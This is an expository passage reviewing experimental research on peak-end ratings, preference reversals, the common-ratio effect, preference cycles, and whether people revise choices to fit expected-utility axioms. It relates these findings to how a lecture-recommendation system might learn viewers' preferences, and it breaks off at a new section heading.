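Most scores describe an experience that has just ended, so they depend on what people remember. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which people watched short plotless films, from penguins at play to an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. Viewers reported how they felt throughout and gave an overall rating at the end. The average of their feelings at the most intense moment and at the final moment predicted the overall ratings well, and including the film's length did not improve the prediction.

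Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether this could lead people to choose more pain. Participants held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of 32 chose the longer one. If people preferred less pain and made only random errors, most would have chosen the shorter trial. Even if everyone had chosen at random, 22 or more would have picked the longer one only about 2.5% of the time.

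Suppose viewers score lectures by averaging the best moment and the last one. One lecture is worth 7 out of 10 throughout its 60 minutes, so it scores 7. Another is worth 5 for 50 minutes, 9 during a five-minute demonstration and 8 during the last five minutes. It scores 8.5, although its average minute is worth only 5.6. If this way of scoring is a mistake, collecting more scores would not correct the order, because all viewers make the same mistake.

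*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a large peak-end effect, but the average of the whole experience predicted people's ratings about as well as the peak and the end did. The peak, end and average probably rise and fall together in most experiences, so the peak-end rule should distort rankings mainly when a lecture's highlights or ending are very different from the rest of it.

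Such a score isn't obviously a mistake. A viewer who wants an enjoyable hour should care about the average minute, but one who wants something to talk about the next day may reasonably care more about the demonstration. The student couldn't tell from either the peak or the average minute whether the lecture was accurate.

### Are preferences constructed when someone asks?

Paul Slovic and others draw a more radical conclusion from preference reversals, arguing that people often have no stored preference that a good enough question could reveal, and instead construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. On this view, the question of whether the student's choice or her star rating expresses her real preference may have no answer. The attraction effect, in which adding a decoy changes the choice between two other options, also fits this account. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction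 of Value*, Ariely and colleagues report that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it.

Loomes and Pogrebna's data contain some of the best evidence that people construct their preferences when asked. People who stated a high value for one bet tended to state a high value for another, with a correlation of 0.92. But the value they stated for a bet correlated only 0.17 with the value inferred from their choices about the same bet. If both methods measured the same preference with a little noise, the second correlation should also have been high. People seem to state values in a consistent way that has little to do with how they choose.

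Other results from the same experiment support the view that preferences are stable. The values inferred from choices contradicted people's direct choices between the two bets in only 13 of 184 cases. Shubatt and Yang also show that people with fixed preferences could produce reversals simply because some options are hard to compare with prices. This means construction isn't needed to explain the usual reversals, though it isn't ruled out.

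Another reason to think many everyday preferences are stable is that researchers choose options that make reversals easy to find. Lichtenstein and Slovic, for example, paired bets that were worth nearly the same on average. A question that adds 0.3 stars to one lecture can't reverse a preference worth two stars, and someone who hates jazz will probably reject a jazz lecture whether she is asked for a choice, a score or a price. Some effects are much larger, though. Asking people to state a value directly nearly tripled the apparent worth of the riskier bet in Loomes and Pogrebna's study. And once a recommender has removed everything a viewer dislikes, the remaining options differ little, so the form of the question can easily decide how they rank.

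## Risky choices and preference cycles: what random error can explain

Preference reversals appear when researchers ask two different kinds of question. People can also violate the axioms of rational choice by answering the same kind of question twice. The French economist Maurice Allais proposed the best-known examples in 1953, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky popularised this one in 1979:

- Problem 1: choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000.
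- Problem 2: choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000.

In Problem 1, 80% of people chose the certain $3,000. In Problem 2, 65% chose the riskier option, the 20% chance of $4,000. Economists call this shift the common-ratio effect because Problem 2 divides both chances of winning by four.

The shift violates independence. Problem 2 is equivalent to a raffle in which a quarter of the tickets win, and the winner gets her choice of the two options in Problem 1. (A 25% chance of an 80% chance is a 20% chance.) The losing tickets pay nothing either way, so they shouldn't affect which prize she wants. Under expected utility, with the utility of winning nothing set to zero, she prefers the safe option in Problem 1 if u($3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u($4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives the condition for preferring the 25% chance of $3,000 in Problem 2.

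### How noise imitates the effect

Dividing by four also shrinks the utility gap between the options, and people make more errors when the gap is small. Suppose everyone prefers the safe option by 0.4 in Problem 1, and therefore by 0.1 in Problem 2. With β = 5, the noisy-choice model predicts that 88% will choose it in Problem 1 and 62% in Problem 2. If the errors are independent, 33% of people will choose the safe option first and the riskier one second, while only 7% will do the opposite. Violations in the expected direction would be over four times as common as the reverse, even though everyone's preferences satisfy independence.

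But however small the gap becomes, this noise leaves the second figure above 50%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, therefore recommend checking whether the majority switches, and prove that this test works under many different models of noise. Kahneman and Tversky's results clearly fail the test, since only 35% chose the safe option in Problem 2.

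Noise doesn't always produce the effect, either. The noisy-choice model adds an error to the value of a whole gamble. If a person's mood instead changes how much she values $4,000, dividing the chances by four shrinks both the error and the gap between the gambles' values by the same factor, so the safe option is chosen equally often in both problems. Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider this the better way to add randomness to expected utility, partly because people in the noisy-choice model can choose gambles that are obviously worse.

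Differences in taste complicate the majority test more seriously. Suppose 70% of people have the preferences above, and the other 30% prefer the riskier option by 2 in Problem 1 and by 0.5 in Problem 2. The safe option's share then falls from 62% to 46%, so the majority switches even though each person satisfies independence. The 30% choose the riskier option almost every time in both problems, while many of the 70% choose it by mistake in Problem 2.

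Even so, differences in taste can't reconcile the noisy-choice model with Kahneman and Tversky's results. If each person's β is the same in both problems, the safe option's share in Problem 2 must be at least 70% of its share in Problem 1, whatever the mix of tastes in the group. Since 80% chose it in Problem 1, at least 56% should choose it in Problem 2.

Many other experiments have found the effect, but some have not. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2023), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, re-examined 143 experimental designs and found the effect in 59%, no effect in 30% and the reverse effect in 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the majority test to the same designs. The majority switched in the expected direction in 41% of them and in the opposite direction in 7%.

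### Asking for values instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argue that researchers can infer little from such choices without strong assumptions about noise. Most published results are compatible with expected utility if one allows any mixture of tastes and any error rate below 50%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that this standard is too lenient to detect real violations. They simulated 10,000 experiments on people whose preferences violated independence. The lenient standard detected the violation in 3 experiments, while the majority test detected it in 9,727.

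McGranaghan and colleagues' solution was to ask people for values. In the example above, they would ask what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and what sum would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Expected utility implies that the two sums are equal. If people have a common-ratio preference, the second sum will be higher. The researchers found no systematic common-ratio preference among 900 people in an online experiment. The same people also made choices, which showed how noise can produce the effect in someone without the preference.

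This method has its own problem with noise. Suppose a woman's utility for money is its square root, and her answers to both questions would be $100 without error, which has a utility of 10. In the first question, an error of 2 in utility leads her to answer $64 or $144, which average $104. In the second, she is judging a 25% chance of the sum, so the same error in the gamble's utility shifts the sum's utility by 8. She answers $4 or $324, which average $164. Her average answers show a common-ratio preference that she doesn't have.

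This bias would create the effect, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. However, larger errors in the first question could reverse the direction of the bias. The researchers also compared how often each sum was the higher one. This avoids the problem with averages, but Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that it can mislead if a person's two errors are related in certain ways.

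Errors in valuations can also be biased from the start. In Shubatt and Yang's *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity* (2026), 252 people valued pairs of gambles with equal average payoffs in four formats. In one format, they named an amount of money such that a 20% chance of winning it would be as good as the gamble. In another, they named the chance of winning $30 that would be as good. The typical ranking of the gambles depended on the format, which is hard to explain if errors average out. However, Shubatt and Yang's model implies that the method of McGranaghan and colleagues is sound, because its two questions are about equally difficult and the biases should cancel when one answer is subtracted from the other.

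A larger experiment, with 2,102 participants, has since narrowed the disagreement. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) varied the probabilities much more widely. They found a common-ratio preference when the probabilities were close to those in the classic problems, but it weakened as the scaling became milder and disappeared at the two mildest scalings they tried. So the preference seems to be real for the classic gambles, but it is not a general feature of how people treat risk.

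### Repeating the choice eleven times

Another way to separate preferences from noise is to ask each person the same question many times, so that differences in taste between people don't complicate the results. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices eleven times and recorded how long they took. People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. The researchers therefore inferred that someone preferred the safe option only if, for every length of time, she had made at least as many safe choices as risky ones within that time. One student chose the riskier option 6 times out of 11 but did not meet the corresponding condition for preferring it, so the researchers drew no conclusion about her preference.

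The condition revealed a preference in 89% of cases. In the three common-ratio problems, 52% to 65% of students preferred the riskier option when neither option was certain, but only 9% to 14% did when the safer option was certain. The researchers conclude that random error can't explain this difference, whatever the shape of the errors or of people's utilities.

That seems right, but these may not be the students' true preferences. The hurried viewer described earlier had a head start that led her to choose the worse lecture slightly more often than the better one. She chooses it more often under every time limit, so the method would count it as her preference. If certainty gives an option a similar head start, the method would count that bias as a preference too.

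Ratings may not show the common ratio effect. *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* reports that the most common choices followed Allais's pattern, while the most common ratings of happiness with the same options were consistently cautious. A system that learned from choices and one that learned from ratings would reach different conclusions about whether these people violate independence.

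### When noise inside the mind becomes bias

Some economists put the error earlier than the noisy-choice model does, in how people perceive the numbers. This can turn noise into bias.

Suppose a person has only a rough impression of a number. If she also knows which numbers are common, her best estimate combines the two. Let the impression r equal the true number x plus noise with variance ν², and let her expectations follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Her best estimate is then

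estimate = w × r + (1 − w) × μ, where w = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Over many occasions the noise in r averages out, and her average estimate is wx + (1 − w)μ. If x is 90, μ is 50 and w is 0.8, the average is 82. She uses her information as well as she can on each occasion, but an observer would see a steady bias towards 50.

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, use this idea to explain why people turn down small gambles that would pay well on average, and why their answers vary when they face the same gamble again. Suppose someone wants to win as much money as possible on average, and must choose between $10 for certain and a 50% chance of a larger prize. She should prefer the gamble if the prize is above $20. But if her impressions shrink the logarithm of the ratio between the amounts to 80% of its true size, she will usually refuse until the prize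 reaches about $23.80, and so will look averse to risk even though she doesn't dislike it.

Imprecision about probabilities can have a similar effect. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) measured how unsure people were about which decision was best for them. Unsure people responded too weakly to the stated probabilities and made decisions closer to an intermediate option. Enke and Graeber link this to the familiar finding that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

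This kind of imprecision can produce the majority switch that ordinary noise can't. Suppose people value money in proportion to its amount and perceive certainty correctly, but treat every other probability as a fifth closer to 50% than it is.

| Option | Stated chance | Perceived chance | Actual average payoff | Perceived average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, $3,000 | 100% | 100% | $3,000 | $3,000 |
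| Problem 1, $4,000 | 80% | 74% | $3,200 | $2,960 |
| Problem 2, $3,000 | 25% | 30% | $750 | $900 |
| Problem 2, $4,000 | 20% | 26% | $800 | $1,040 |

These people choose the safe option in Problem 1 and the riskier one in Problem 2. If they perceived the probabilities accurately, they would choose the riskier option both times. The majority test therefore rules out errors that people make after valuing the options, but it can't distinguish a taste for certainty from a misperception of probability.

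That difference matters to anyone trying to learn a deliberated preference, since a calculator might correct a misperception but wouldn't change a taste. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate the two by removing the risk. People valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for sure. That mirror is worth $2.50, so attitudes to risk shouldn't affect how people value it. But people misvalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries, and those who made larger errors with mirrors also showed stronger anomalies with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of the task.

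Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, attribute the similarity between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing experiment. They found that the similarity came from the 75% of participants who had made mistakes on comprehension questions. These participants also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Oprea replies that some of the criticisms refute claims he never made, and that his paper was about what the standard theory of risky choice describes and did not reject that theory.

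The criticism weakens the result considerably, because someone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will value it like one. But looking only at the other 25% also has a drawback, because people who answer every comprehension question correctly are probably better than average at working out 10% of $25. They would make few errors with mirrors even if difficulty explained most people's behaviour.

It can also be hard to tell whether a difficult comparison makes people's judgments noisier or biases them. Mezzadri and Woodford fitted models to their experiment on comparing averages of numbers. Noise that grew with the differences within pairs best explained one group's judgments, while a distortion of the differences themselves better explained another's. Models that combined the two did best overall.

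### A mixture of calculation and shortcuts

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025), in *Noise and Bias*, propose that people sometimes calculate, with errors, and sometimes use a shortcut. With probability α, the shortcut determines the choice, and it selects its favoured option with probability h. Otherwise the person compares utilities, as in the noisy-choice model. The chance that she chooses the shortcut's favourite is

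(1 − α) × (chance from comparing utilities) + α × h

When the two options have equal utility, comparing them gives 50%, so any departure from 50% must come from the shortcut.

The first experiment tested a shortcut in judging probabilities. In each of 300 rounds, a computer picked one of two urns and drew four balls from it, putting each ball back before drawing the next. The 166 participants knew how likely each urn was to be picked, and had to guess which urn the balls came from. In one version, the left-hand urn held 7 black balls and 3 white ones, the right-hand urn held 3 black and 7 white, and the computer picked the left-hand urn 30% of the time. If three of the four balls were black, the chance that they came from the left-hand urn rose to 70%. A participant who ignored the balls and relied on the starting odds would guess the right-hand urn, even though the left-hand one was more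 likely.

People gave the starting odds almost twice as much weight as the evidence from the balls, though the two should count equally. They were more accurate when one urn was much more likely than the other, as a model of noise predicts. But among equally difficult rounds, they made more errors when the starting odds pointed to the wrong urn. Pooling all the rounds would have hidden how much of the error came from noise and how much from overweighting the starting odds.

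The second experiment tested the common-ratio effect again, along with a related effect, in 128 students in Cologne. The expected violation occurred in 34.6% of cases and its opposite in 8.2%. These figures are close to the 33% and 7% in the example with noise alone, so on their own they are no evidence of bias. The researchers therefore used 32 separate choices to estimate each student's utility function, then examined choices between options with almost equal estimated utility. Students chose a certain option about 77% of the time when one was available, but showed no detectable preference for the safer option when neither was certain.

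The researchers calculate from the size of this lean towards certainty that the shortcut determined at least 56% of choices involving a certain option. This calculation assumes that the lean comes from a shortcut, but someone who simply likes certainty would also choose the certain option 77% of the time when an expected-utility formula rated the two options as equal. The experiment is good evidence that people favour certainty by more than noise can explain, but weaker evidence that doing so is a mistake.

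Response times offer some support for the mixture. In both experiments, when the shortcut and the calculation disagreed, errors were on average faster than correct answers, and when they agreed, errors were slower. The model predicts this because shortcuts are quick. But a single process with a head start towards the certain option would produce the same pattern. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also worked on the experiment with eleven repetitions, and the paper on that experiment attributes the same effect to true preferences. Both papers show that the effect is systematic, and they differ mainly in whether they call it a preference or a bias.

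### Preferences that go round in circles

Cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, violate transitivity. A single observed cycle is weak evidence of intransitive preferences, because someone who chooses at random within each pair of three options will produce one a quarter of the time. Researchers therefore need repeated choices to distinguish cyclic preferences from random error.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky designed five gambles to produce a cycle:

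| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky wrote the prizes as numbers but showed the chances as shaded parts of a circle, which made small differences in probability hard to see. Several participants usually chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, so they preferred A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. The difference in probability between A and E was obvious, and they usually chose E over A. Tversky had selected these participants because they showed signs of the pattern in an earlier session, so the experiment shows that such cycles can occur but not how common they are.

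Noise around fixed utilities can't explain repeated cycles of this kind. If A has a higher utility than B, and B than C, then people will choose A over C more than half the time. But people's preferences might change from one occasion to the next, and this can produce cycles. Suppose a viewer is equally likely to be in any of three moods. She ranks three lectures A, B, C in the first mood; B, C, A in the second; and C, A, B in the third. Over many choices, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. The majorities form a cycle, although her preferences are transitive in every mood.

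Changing moods can explain only some cycles. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the three shares can't add up to more than 200%. Shares of 73% each add up to 219%, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober used such limits to reanalyse evidence for cycles, and found that most of the data were compatible with preferences that vary but are always transitive.

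But data compatible with transitive preferences don't prove that people have them. Someone whose preferences form a cycle but who errs 35% of the time will follow the cycle in 65% of her choices at each step. Her three shares add up to 195%, so she passes the test. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues mention a later study that applied their response-time method to risky choices and found violations of transitivity. Cycles therefore probably exist, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the common-ratio effect, and many apparent cycles may only reflect changing preferences.

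The habit of overlooking small differences, which produces Tversky's cycle, may matter more for quick ratings than the cycle itself. Suppose a site has five lectures on the same topic, each slightly livelier and slightly less accurate than the one before, and viewers compare only neighbouring ones. If they overlook the small differences in accuracy, the site will rank the liveliest and least accurate lecture first. Most viewers might reject that lecture if they saw it beside the most accurate one, but they never make that comparison, so the cycle never appears in the site's data.

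## Whether reflection brings people to the axioms, and when it makes ratings worse

A system that fits utilities to a person's choices treats any choices that don't fit as errors. This makes sense if she would obey the axioms after thinking her choices over. If she would still break an axiom after careful thought, the system is correcting something she doesn't regard as wrong.

Which axioms matter depends on what the system has to do. To rank lectures, it needs complete and transitive preferences. It needs independence only if the options are risky, for example when it must compare a lecture that a viewer may love or hate with one she will certainly find acceptable.

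### Savage corrects himself

In 1952, at a conference in Paris, the statistician Leonard Savage presented his own version of the axioms. Over lunch, Maurice Allais asked him to make two imaginary choices between gambles, and Savage's answers broke one of them. He later pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
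| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage had preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same for both gambles in a pair. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 the same as Gamble 4. He asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he decided that he preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answers.

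He could equally have become consistent by changing his other answer and taking Gamble 2. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, find that he never explained why the table was a better guide than Allais's description. Allais's wording encourages people to compare an 89% chance of winning nothing with a 90% chance, which seem almost the same. In the table, they are more likely to compare no chance of losing out with a small one, which seem very different.

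Savage's other example has the same gap. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the extra cost seems trifling. He then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car. Savage calls the temptation the error, but the man could also conclude that he is usually too reluctant to spend money on radios. Reflection made Savage consistent, and the way he pictured the problem determined which of his preferences he kept.

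### Arguing with people about independence

Most people in a similar exercise did not follow Savage. In *Who accepts Savage's axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make choices like Allais's, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and asked them to choose again. At the end, 17 of the 29 gave Allais's pair of answers. In a second experiment, other people read and rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but their choices mostly obeyed the axiom. Slovic and Tversky did not know how to reconcile the two results.

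The choices were imaginary and the groups were small. A more recent version of the first experiment used real money and 147 people at a German university. Before reading an argument, 60 people violated independence, about as often in Allais's direction as in the opposite one, as would happen if they were making random errors. After reading it, 61 people violated independence, 50 in Allais's direction and 11 in the other.

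The total hardly changed because the arguments moved people in both directions. Of the 60 people who had violated the axiom, 32 switched to obeying it. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 switched to violating it, nearly all in Allais's direction. If all the violations had been slips, reflection should have reduced both kinds. Instead, it added to Allais's kind and removed most of the opposite kind. The design probably contributed to this imbalance, since nobody read an argument for the opposite violation. Still, waiting for these people to reflect would have given a system data that fitted expected utility no better than before.

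### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people to judge the axioms before they had made any choices they might want to defend. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six axioms as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles. For each axiom, participants could let the researchers use it to make a choice for them, or choose for themselves. One choice from the experiment later determined their pay. Participants also saw a "control" version of each axiom that reversed its conclusion. The control version of transitivity, for example, was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A.

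Participants accepted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the control versions about 10%. They then chose between gambles that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Accepting an axiom didn't help people follow it. Those who had accepted one violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, participants saw each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their own choices. They could change the choices, give up the axiom, do both or do neither. In 47% of 468 conflicts they changed their choices to fit the axiom, in 13% they gave up the axiom, and in 37% they left the conflict as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

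The results differ greatly between axioms, which the overall figure doesn't show. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means here that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when C is unavailable. Dominance means preferring a gamble if it has at least as good a chance as the other of paying any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount. Branch independence means that if two gambles share a prize with the same probability, changing that prize in both shouldn't change the choice between them. Consistency means making the same choice each time the same options are offered.

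| Axiom | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Some of these changes would have happened even if participants had no respect for the axioms. When participants had accepted a control version and then broken it, they changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time, which roughly measures how often people revise just because their choices conflict with a rule on the screen. In an online experiment on independence with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31%. So the online results provide no evidence that people regard violations of independence as mistakes.

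Random error can also make a second answer look better reasoned than the first. Suppose someone breaks an axiom 30% of the time through random slips. If she answered the same questions afresh, she would satisfy it in 70% of the cases where she had broken it before, without having learned anything. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could see their old answers, so they weren't starting afresh, but those who had hesitated could switch without giving up much. One participant wrote that the choices that conflicted with the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose".

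Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data so that people with many conflicts didn't count for more than others. They found that participants were reliably more willing to revise towards an axiom than towards its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. For the others, the difference could be chance. This is weak evidence against the consistency axiom in particular, because that comparison rests on only seven conflicts with the axiom's control version.

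They then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. Participants who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% among those who had accepted and broken its opposite. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but most violations went uncorrected. Participants also distinguished less between the rules than those in the laboratory had. In the new experiment, 78% accepted the axiom and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% must have accepted both, even though the two contradict each other.

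This is fairly good news for ranking lectures, which needs transitivity and irrelevant alternatives but not independence. A decoy can lead people to break the irrelevant alternatives axiom, as in the petrol experiment, where many people also corrected themselves. But a lecture site rarely shows viewers their inconsistencies, and the online result suggests that many people wouldn't correct them even if it did.

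Bayle and colleagues suggest that the results on independence may be weaker either because people reject the axiom or because it is too complicated for them to recognise that they have broken it. If they reject it, a learning system should model the violation as part of their preference, but if they don't understand it, their refusal to revise shows little about what they want.

### Counting people who reject an axiom

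Nielsen and Rehbeck asked for revisions only from people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it. Their conflicts therefore exclude anyone who rejected the axiom, broke it and stood by both decisions, although such a person is the clearest example of a deliberate violator.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, included such people in a similar experiment at the University of Bonn. They dropped the control rules, which could make ordinary axioms look good by comparison, and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. Participants could revise choices that already obeyed an axiom, and saw all their choices relating to that axiom together. In the main analysis, 237 people each considered four axioms.

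Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Of all the cases in which someone initially broke an axiom, about 44% were intentional and 19% were mistakes. The remaining 37% could be either, for instance because the person corrected her choices but still rejected the axiom. Excluding these unclear cases, 70% of violations were intentional.

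The researchers could classify the 45% of participants who showed a clear pattern. Of these, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke axioms only by mistake and 52% broke at least one intentionally. The intentional violators were therefore about 23% of all participants.

It matters a great deal who counts. The table shows how often people gave up the axiom in cases with a clear outcome, meaning that they ended by either obeying the axiom or rejecting it:

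| Axiom | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues, only people who first accepted the axiom | Herweg and colleagues, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 42% | 13% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 7% | 43% | 73% |
| Consistency | 0% | 45% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 0% | 63% | 91% |

Including people who had rejected an axiom from the start adds about 30 percentage points in each row. But the first two columns also differ, and neither is higher in every row, so the choice of whom to count can't explain all of the disagreement. The two teams also used different gambles and meant different axioms by "consistency". Nielsen and Rehbeck meant choosing the same option when the same choice came up again. In the experiment by Herweg and colleagues, consistency meant treating two gambles alike if they gave the same chances of the same prizes, even if the prizes came up on different numbers.

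The counting rule of Herweg and colleagues has the opposite weakness to Nielsen and Rehbeck's, because it would count a participant as an intentional violator if she turned down an axiom, broke it and then clicked through the revision stage without thinking. People left their decision about the axiom unchanged in about 90% of cases. In 29% of the intentional violations, the person changed their mind about the axiom, which is better evidence that they had considered it and decided against it.

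### How the presentation affects the result

The gambles below, from the experiment in Bonn, show how much depends on what people see. Each column is a range of numbers that the computer might draw.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only a 38% chance, so the first dominates. But anyone who takes the first gamble may see a number in the last column come up, get nothing and know that she could have had €30 with the second. A person who wants to avoid that regret has a reason to choose the second.

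When Herweg and colleagues showed which prizes went with which numbers, 52% of participants broke dominance at least once in two problems of this type. Another 112 people saw each gamble as a list of prizes and their total chances, and none broke dominance. The list may hide a good reason for choosing the second gamble, or the columns may distract people from an obvious advantage of the first. Under the dominance axiom, regret is irrelevant, but that is the point in dispute.

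Participants may also revise to please the researcher or to avoid looking confused. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to prevent this by offering every kind of revision in neutral language. But they told participants that their choices were inconsistent with a rule they had accepted. Someone who dislikes contradicting herself can fix that by changing her choices in two small gambles, whatever she thinks of the axiom.

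Their online results fit this suspicion. Participants with below-average scores on puzzles like the bat and ball changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and gave up the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and gave up the axiom in 30%. If people revised because they understood the argument for independence, one would expect the better puzzle-solvers to revise towards it more often. But the low scorers might have made more real mistakes.

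In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball (2020) asked 596 students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers described some choices in several ways that should lead to the same decision if people obey the axioms. They then showed students where their answers conflicted and asked whether they wanted to reconsider. On average, the revised answers were closer to the axioms. Students hadn't been asked to approve a general rule first, so a rule had less influence on their revisions, which makes this better evidence that people want to be consistent across descriptions. But some students may have changed their answers out of embarrassment, since pointing out a conflict suggests that something is wrong.

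Testing people again some weeks later would help to separate conviction from politeness. Someone who has really changed her mind about a gamble should make the new choice again without seeing the rule or her earlier answer. Nielsen and Rehbeck's sessions lasted about an hour and those in Bonn about 90 minutes, so their results can't show how long the revisions would last.

### Is there a rational agent underneath?

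Many welfare economists assume that people have consistent preferences underneath their errors. They call these latent or true preferences, and try to recover them by correcting for the errors. Thaler and Sunstein's case for nudging depends on this idea, because it lets a planner overrule what people choose while claiming to respect what they want.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden deny that psychology supports it. They imagine a man called Joe who, in a cafeteria, takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. They then suppose that he has perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control, and ask why he should now have one fixed preference between the two. Seeing the cake first makes him want it more, even though he knows everything about it, and that isn't a mistake in reasoning. In their view, economists have assumed that each person has a perfectly rational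 agent inside them, behind a faulty layer of psychology, and have not explained how this agent forms its preferences.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has replied that economists can correct preferences for mistakes without believing in an inner agent. This seems right where someone can identify the mistake independently. The student with the history thesis liked a lecture because she wrongly believed it was accurate, and one can correct for that belief without a theory of her inner agent. Joe's case is harder because it involves no false belief.

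Dietrich and colleagues add that breaking an axiom doesn't show which preference is wrong, the same difficulty as with the price of the mug. Savage could tell which of his own preferences was wrong because he approved of one and no longer stood by the other. But an economist who wants to correct a whole population's preferences needs a standard of error that almost everyone would accept, and Savage's change of mind doesn't supply one.

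The dispute affects what a learning system should try to learn. Suppose a viewer chooses lecture A over lecture B 80% of the time when A is at the top of the page, and 30% of the time when B is. The log-odds of choosing A are then 1.39 and −0.85. Someone who believes in latent preferences would treat position as a bias and remove it. If the top position adds equally to the appeal of either lecture, the viewer prefers A by (1.39 − 0.85)/2 = 0.27 in log-odds, and the top position adds 1.12.

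If Infante and colleagues are right, 0.27 only summarizes what the viewer does on pages that show each lecture first equally often. She wants A on one page and B on another, and neither page shows her real preference. A system could learn how her preference depends on the page, and treat one lecture as better only if she chooses it in both positions. When her choice changes with position, the system would have to let her decide or state that its layout determines the choice.

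Gilboa's test gives a third target: whatever a person still stands by after seeing an analysis of her behaviour. If she takes a guaranteed prize over a slightly better gamble and still defends this after hearing about the independence axiom, the system would need a model that gives certainty extra weight. This target suits the evidence best, since some people correct themselves and others don't. It also takes more work to learn, because the system has to find out which kind of person it is dealing with, and the experiments above show that the way it asks can change the answer.

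### When analysis makes a rating worse

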